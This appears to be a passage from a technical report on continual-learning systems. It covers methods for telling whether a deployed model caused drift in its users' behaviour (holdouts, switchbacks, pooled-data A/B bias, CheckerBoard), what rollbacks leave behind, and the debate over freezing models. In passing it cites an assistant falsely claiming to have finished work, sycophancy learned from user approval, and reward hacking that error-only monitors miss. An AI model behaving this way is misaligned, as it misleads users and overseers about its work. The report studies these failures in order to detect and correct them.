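Behdin and colleagues advise companies with continual learners to monitor performance, safety constraints and changes in the data while the system runs, and to keep fallback policies ready. They recommend treating checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which conflicts with the need for a fixed reference unless the company saves some versions unchanged. They also suggest deliberately disturbing the rewards or data during development to see how well a system adapts. Companies could test their monitors similarly by adding a slow drift of known size and counting the checkpoints until the alarm goes off.

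*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary drift detectors cannot show whether a model caused the change they detect. Even when an alarm is real, a company may therefore have to switch to a fallback before it knows what went wrong.

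## Finding out whether the system caused the drift, and undoing it

A drift alarm may mean that the system has changed its users, but a new season, a competitor's launch or a change in who signs up can also trigger it. The right response depends on the cause, since rolling back the model does nothing about a new season, but a feedback loop will continue if the company ignores it. Logs alone rarely reveal the cause, because the model and the world change at the same time. A company can learn more from an experiment that gives a different version of the model to some users, or to everyone at certain hours.

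### Holdouts, staggered starts and switchbacks

A long-term holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who keep getting one saved version of the model while everyone else gets the updates. Both groups experience the same seasons and news, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the updates.

In the earlier example, an assistant's rate of false claims to have finished its work rose from 5% to 17% in 30 days. If the rate in a holdout rose to 8% over the same period, outside changes such as harder requests would explain 3 points of the increase, and the updates would explain the other 9. The company could then give the saved version to a random sample of people who had been using the updated one. If the rate in this sample were 10%, 2 of those 9 points would come from the updates changing people's requests, and the other 7 from the change in the model itself.

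A holdout has to last as long as users take to respond. If users move a tenth of the remaining distance to their final response each day, a month-long holdout captures about 96% of the change. If they move only a hundredth, it captures 26%, and reaching 95% takes about ten months. By then the saved version is also out of date. A music recommender frozen in January has no data on songs released in June, so part of the difference between the groups will be due to its age.

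Users in a holdout also see content from the same creators as everyone else, and creators respond to the version that most people use. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in tests before launch but appeared to improve results afterwards, possibly because creators redesigned their thumbnails. A holdout would miss this effect because both groups would see the redesigned thumbnails. The paper gives no figures, and other things may have changed after the launch, so it is weak evidence of how large such effects are.

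With a staggered start, a company moves random groups of users from the saved version to the updating one at different times, perhaps a tenth of users each month. After six months, the first group has used the updating system for six months and the sixth group for one, but both now have the same version. Any difference in their behaviour therefore comes from the first group's longer exposure. The company has to count everyone it assigned to each group, including people who have left, because otherwise a system that drives away its least satisfied users will seem to make people happier over time.

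Neither method works well for Lyft, because its drivers and riders share one market. If half the riders had the new matching algorithm, it would spread drivers around the city more evenly, and the other half would benefit too. Lyft instead used a switchback test, which alternates two policies for everyone. Azagirre and colleagues describe a simplified version of the schedule:

1. In each region, they divide the week into 168 one-hour periods and randomly assign every odd-numbered hour to the new or the old algorithm.
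2. The following even-numbered hour gets the other algorithm.
3. In the second week, every hour gets the opposite of what it had in the first.
4. They discard data from just before and just after each switch, then compare the remaining hours.

The second week matters because demand follows a weekly pattern. Hu (2026) points out in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* that if a ride-hailing company alternates algorithms every hour, the period from 8 to 9 am always gets the same one. The morning peak can then look like an effect of that algorithm.

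Switchbacks assume that a policy's effects fade within a known time, called the carryover period. If a policy runs for ℓ minutes at a time and its predecessor's effects last m minutes, only a fraction

(ℓ − m)/ℓ

of the data reflects one policy alone. With hourly switching and a carryover of 15 minutes, this is 75%, and with a carryover of an hour or more, it is zero. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends randomising about once per carryover period, so every two hours if effects last two hours. Hu's design instead varies the length of each run at random. It seldom switches during the carryover period and switches much more readily afterwards. Compared with a coin toss for each fixed block, this lowers the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32%.

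Lyft's hourly switching between algorithms may have understated the new algorithm's benefit, because a car that the new algorithm places well at 8:50 may still be well placed at 9:30, when the old algorithm is running.

Switchbacks are much less suitable for slow changes in taste. If recommendations affect listeners for a month, each run has to last more than a month, so a year allows only a few comparisons. If the effect is permanent, no schedule works, because every run after the first includes people the other policy has already changed.

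| Design | What the company compares | What it identifies | How long it must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen holdout | users of one saved version and users who get the updates | the combined effect of the updates | until users have mostly responded, which can take months |
| Staggered start | users who joined the updating system at different times | the effect of longer exposure | at least as long as the longest exposure of interest |
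| Switchback | the same market under two policies at different times | effects that fade between switches | many switches, with runs at least about as long as the carryover; Lyft's test took a month |

### When both groups feed one training set

An A/B test can fail to detect drift if the company trains both models on pooled data from both groups. Suppose version B draws its users towards celebrity gossip. Their clicks enter the shared data, version A learns to recommend gossip too, and the difference between the groups shrinks while both drift.

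In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They found signs of it in a test that assigned whole countries to one of two versions of a large recommender. One version promoted recently published content. Viewing of recent content also rose in countries without this version if their tastes overlapped strongly with those of the countries that had it. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous, but a leak through the shared training data would produce this pattern.

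In the most severe simulated cases, bias made users appear to take up an algorithm's recommendations nearly ten times as often as they did. The bias usually shrank as the algorithm served a larger share of users, which suggests that the algorithm had been benefiting from the other algorithm's exploration.

Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, measured the error in a simulated video service with long and short videos. The service ranked videos by a weighted sum of its predictions of whether the user would finish the video and how long the user would stay. The two versions differed only in the weight on finishing, which was 10 in one and 9 in the other. Si ran the test 100 times, with 1.28 million users each, under four ways of training the models. He also tested two identical versions, where every reported difference is a false alarm. The table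 gives the results for time spent watching.

| Training during the test | Average error | Spread across repeated tests | False alarms with identical versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
| No retraining | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Separate data for each version | 0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| Pooled data with weights | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

With pooled data, the average error was about seven times the standard error an analyst would calculate from a single test, so the analyst would report a precise but wrong result. Freezing both models did not help much, because it also removed each version's effects on its own later training.

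Training each version only on its own users' data nearly eliminated the average error, but it made two identical versions look significantly different in 65% of tests, probably because small chance differences in the data sent the two models in different directions. The usual significance test treats every user as independent evidence, although all the users in a group depend on the same model. A company that relied on this test could blame its updates for drift that was due to chance.

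Si's remedy keeps all the data but changes how much each record counts. A separate model estimates the probability G(x) that a record with features x came from a user of the new version. If a share p of users have the new version, the weights are

G(x)/p for training the new version, and (1 − G(x))/(1 − p) for training the old one.

With an even split between the old and new versions, a type of record that comes from the new version's users 60% of the time gets a weight of 1.2 in the new version's training and 0.8 in the old one's. If the estimates are right, each model trains on the mixture of data that its own users would have produced. In tests on the share of short videos, the method still gave false alarms 45% of the time, so analysts also need better measures of uncertainty.

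Pooled data can even make the worse algorithm perform better in a test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies greedy learners, which can get stuck on the worse option when they learn alone. When a greedy learner shares data with an algorithm that explores, it learns which option is better without losing reward to exploration. It then looks better in the test, but its advantage disappears once the company gives it to everyone, because no algorithm is exploring any more.

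Li and colleagues propose checking for this by gradually increasing the apparent winner's share of users. If overall performance falls as its share rises, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm. If the worse algorithm does badly because it explores too much, pooling the data does not reverse the result.

A model can also learn false patterns from pooled data when the versions have different information. In a hypothetical example, version B has data on which customers are parents and shows them toys, which they often click. Version A lacks that data, so it learns from the pooled clicks that toys are popular and shows them to everyone. In simulations of this kind of error, *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) found that training the models on separate data fixed it but left each model with a smaller sample.

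Completely isolating test groups can itself reduce viewing time. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, ran tests at Snap in which every group had the same algorithm, but viewers saw videos only from creators in their own group. When the share of creators fell from 70% to 10%, viewing time for new and unfamiliar content fell by 12.3%. In a group with only 2% of creators and viewers, it fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

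A bigger catalogue may not solve this. In one of their models, a few videos suit a viewer far better than the rest, and keeping only a share p of a large catalogue loses a fraction 1 − p^(1/α) of the best match's value. The number α is lower when exceptional matches are more common. With α = 15, keeping a tenth of the catalogue loses 14% of that value, whether the platform has a million videos or a billion.

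In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the error from pooling logs from different models in a live advertising system. They first gave a new model all the traffic for two days, so it trained only on data from its own decisions, and saved it as a reference. For the next two days, the new model and the old model shared the traffic, producing mixed logs. The researchers then trained the new model on these logs in several ways, froze all the models, including the reference, and compared the results with the reference for three days.

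The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference, 9.73 for the model trained on pooled logs, and 10.74 for the model trained only on its own logs. With records removed where the old model had bid more than the new one would have, the cost was 20.02, close to the reference. The low cost with pooled logs could have been mistaken for an improvement, but it did not reflect how the new model would perform by itself. The test's design is more useful than its numbers, because it covered only one advertiser and the 95% intervals for the reference (13.33 to 32.16) and the pooled model (5.95 to 20.08) overlap.

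### Detecting drift by varying the predictions

All these experiments need a second model or a second group of users. CheckerBoard, a 2024 method by Gower-Winter and colleagues, tests for the system's influence in a single stream of data. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern and checks whether the data follow it.

1. The method divides the range of one feature, such as income, into bands and predicts "yes" for some bands and "no" for the others, whatever the truth.
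2. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the two predictions. It keeps swapping them at regular intervals.
3. Within each interval, it compares the first cases with the last to see which kinds have become more common.
4. A statistical test then checks whether these changes differ between cases that the pattern classified correctly and cases that it classified wrongly.

If a lender's approvals attract more applicants like those it approved, applications will shift towards whichever bands it currently approves. An economic downturn might also change who applies, but that change would be unlikely to reverse each time the lender swapped its predictions.

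The researchers tested the method on artificial streams of 100,000 cases in which correct predictions made similar cases more common. It usually detected strong influence but often missed weak influence, especially when the intervals were short. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they happened more often than the swaps. With no influence at all, the method gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs. The researchers consider this low, but it is far above the 1% level they set for the test.

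ADWIN, the adaptive windowing method described earlier, was better at detecting the drift when paired with a simple classifier that influenced the data, but unlike CheckerBoard, it cannot identify the cause. DDM, which detects drift from a rising error rate, detected none in any of the tests. The classifier's influence made the cases it got right more common, so its error rate could fall while the data drifted. A monitor that tracks only errors would miss this kind of reward hacking for the same reason.

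The method also has to run before the system settles. At a performatively stable point, the data have stopped changing, so there is no drift to detect, even if the system caused all the earlier drift. The method was weaker when combined with a working model. When that model itself influenced the data, detection was already noticeably worse with the model handling a quarter of the cases.

No suitable real data existed, so the researchers added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on two of them unless the influence was very weak. It failed on the third, a set of card transactions in which 0.172% belonged to the rarer class.

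The largest practical obstacle is that the method deliberately makes wrong predictions. A music service could play some listeners the wrong song for an hour, but a bank could hardly refuse good borrowers to see whether fewer of them applied next time. The method could also miss slow responses. If a population remembers earlier models and takes months to adjust, swapping the predictions every few days may average out the effect the method is meant to find.

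### What a rollback leaves behind

Once a company knows that its updates caused the drift, the quickest remedy is to restore a saved version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rollback restores the model's parameters, but it doesn't undo changes the drift may have caused in the logged data, users' habits and the content that other people made in response.

Retraining on logged data can bring the problem back. In the earlier example, a bank's high interest rate doubles its borrowers' default rate from 10% to 20%. Suppose the bank has been charging the high rate and goes back to the model that predicts 10%. If it later retrains on all its records without taking the interest rate into account, and more than half of those records come from the high-rate period, the new model will predict more than 15%, the bank's threshold for charging the high rate. The bank will then charge the high rate again,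 and defaults will return to 20%.

A clean restart avoids this by also discarding the data and any saved memories that the system has collected since the drift began. The company has to know when the drift began, which is difficult if it was slow. It also has to trace where the data went. OpenAI, for example, had already begun training another model by the time it found out why its models were mentioning goblins.

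Neither a rollback nor a clean restart returns users to their earlier behavior. Luo and colleagues found that late-night viewing stayed higher for weeks after the platform had stopped promoting the sleep reminders. On X, after researchers turned the algorithm off, people kept following the accounts it had led them to. If a tenth of the remaining change in users' behavior fades each day, 48% of the original change is left after a week and 4% after a month, though some changes may never reverse.

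The company could try to push users back towards their old tastes, but that would be another attempt to steer them, and some users may have changed their minds for good reasons.

Content and code also remain after a rollback. Creators who redesigned their thumbnails or learned to write clickbait will not change back the same day. Code that a faulty assistant wrote stays in its users' projects, where the restored version will read it and build on it. A company can stop recommending the clickbait, but it needs its customers' help to remove faulty code from their software.

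| What has changed | After restoring a saved version | After a clean restart | After an episodic reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | restored | restored | restored from a clean checkpoint |
| Logged data and saved memories | still there | gone, if the company can identify them | gone, if developers discard the attempts |
| Users' habits and tastes | still changed, though they may fade | still changed, though they may fade | simulated users start again |
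| Other people's content and code | still there | still there | the original files return |

In episodic training, developers can remove all four kinds of change by resetting the environment, restoring a clean checkpoint and deleting the bad attempts. They can fix incomplete resets, such as the one that left a cache on Composer's disk. After deployment, however, developers cannot restore a system's users to an earlier state.

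The speed of recovery can help show whether the drift was in the model or in how people used it. If false claims of success fall from 17% to 10% as soon as the company restores the old model, the new parameters were probably responsible for most of the increase. If the rest of the increase fades over several weeks, users' habits are a more likely cause of that part. Restoring the old model for a random half of users first would separate the effect of restoring it from outside changes, but would leave the other half with the faulty version for longer.

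### The dispute over frozen systems

These limits on correction are one reason to freeze a model before release. Behdin and colleagues argue against freezing, but first set out the case for it. Developers can test a fixed policy at length, list the ways it fails and establish how badly it can perform before anyone uses it. If a model keeps learning, these results apply only to the version tested.

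Behdin and her co-authors answer that a fixed policy is not a safer alternative, because as the world around it changes, it either becomes less safe or needs people to intervene, which has its own risks. They add that safety rules change too, and that a continual learner may be able to adapt to new rules without complete retraining.

A fixed controller eventually fails on a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, while one that keeps learning continues to work. Robots provide more practical evidence, because controllers trained in simulation often fail on real machines, whose friction, wear and sensors differ from the simulation. These cases show that a fixed policy can deteriorate. We can learn less from them about reward hacking, because keeping a pendulum upright is close to what the designers want, whereas clicks and approval are much weaker proxies.

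Their two main commercial examples are Cursor Tab, which had a higher acceptance rate, and Lyft, which had higher revenue and shorter pickup times. These results also do not show whether continual learning caused more or less harm than a frozen model would have. Lyft's own engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

The simulations by Williams and colleagues support freezing, because a frozen copy of their model would not have learned the harmful behaviour that came from training on users' approval. But OpenAI tested and froze its April 2025 version of GPT-4o before release, and the model was still sycophantic. Exhaustive testing is possible for a small controller with few inputs, but nobody can test a language model on every conversation it might have.

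In one simulation of medical software by Feng and colleagues, software that never changed did worse than software with carefully approved updates. It did better in another simulation, where changing conditions made bad updates look good. Whether freezing the software was safer depended on how reliably the tests distinguished good updates from bad ones.

Another argument for freezing a model is that some harm cannot be undone. Learning after release is more training, done on real people instead of in a sandbox. It can make a mistake less likely next time, but it cannot help someone who has already stopped taking a necessary medicine on an assistant's advice. Updating every five hours is therefore a much better safeguard against annoying suggestions than against a single catastrophic action. This follows from the definition of irreversible harm, but it does not mean that a frozen model is less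 likely to take such an action.

Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that real systems can fail irreversibly, and that a learner may treat a rare disaster as impossible because it has never seen one. They cite research on training agents to act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. A company could also let a system learn which suggestions to make but have fixed rules or a person control actions such as deleting data or moving money. Behdin and colleagues also recommend fallback policies. A fallback is usually a tested version that the company has stopped updating, so it goes out of date like any other frozen model, and the company has to keep testing it on current users' requests.
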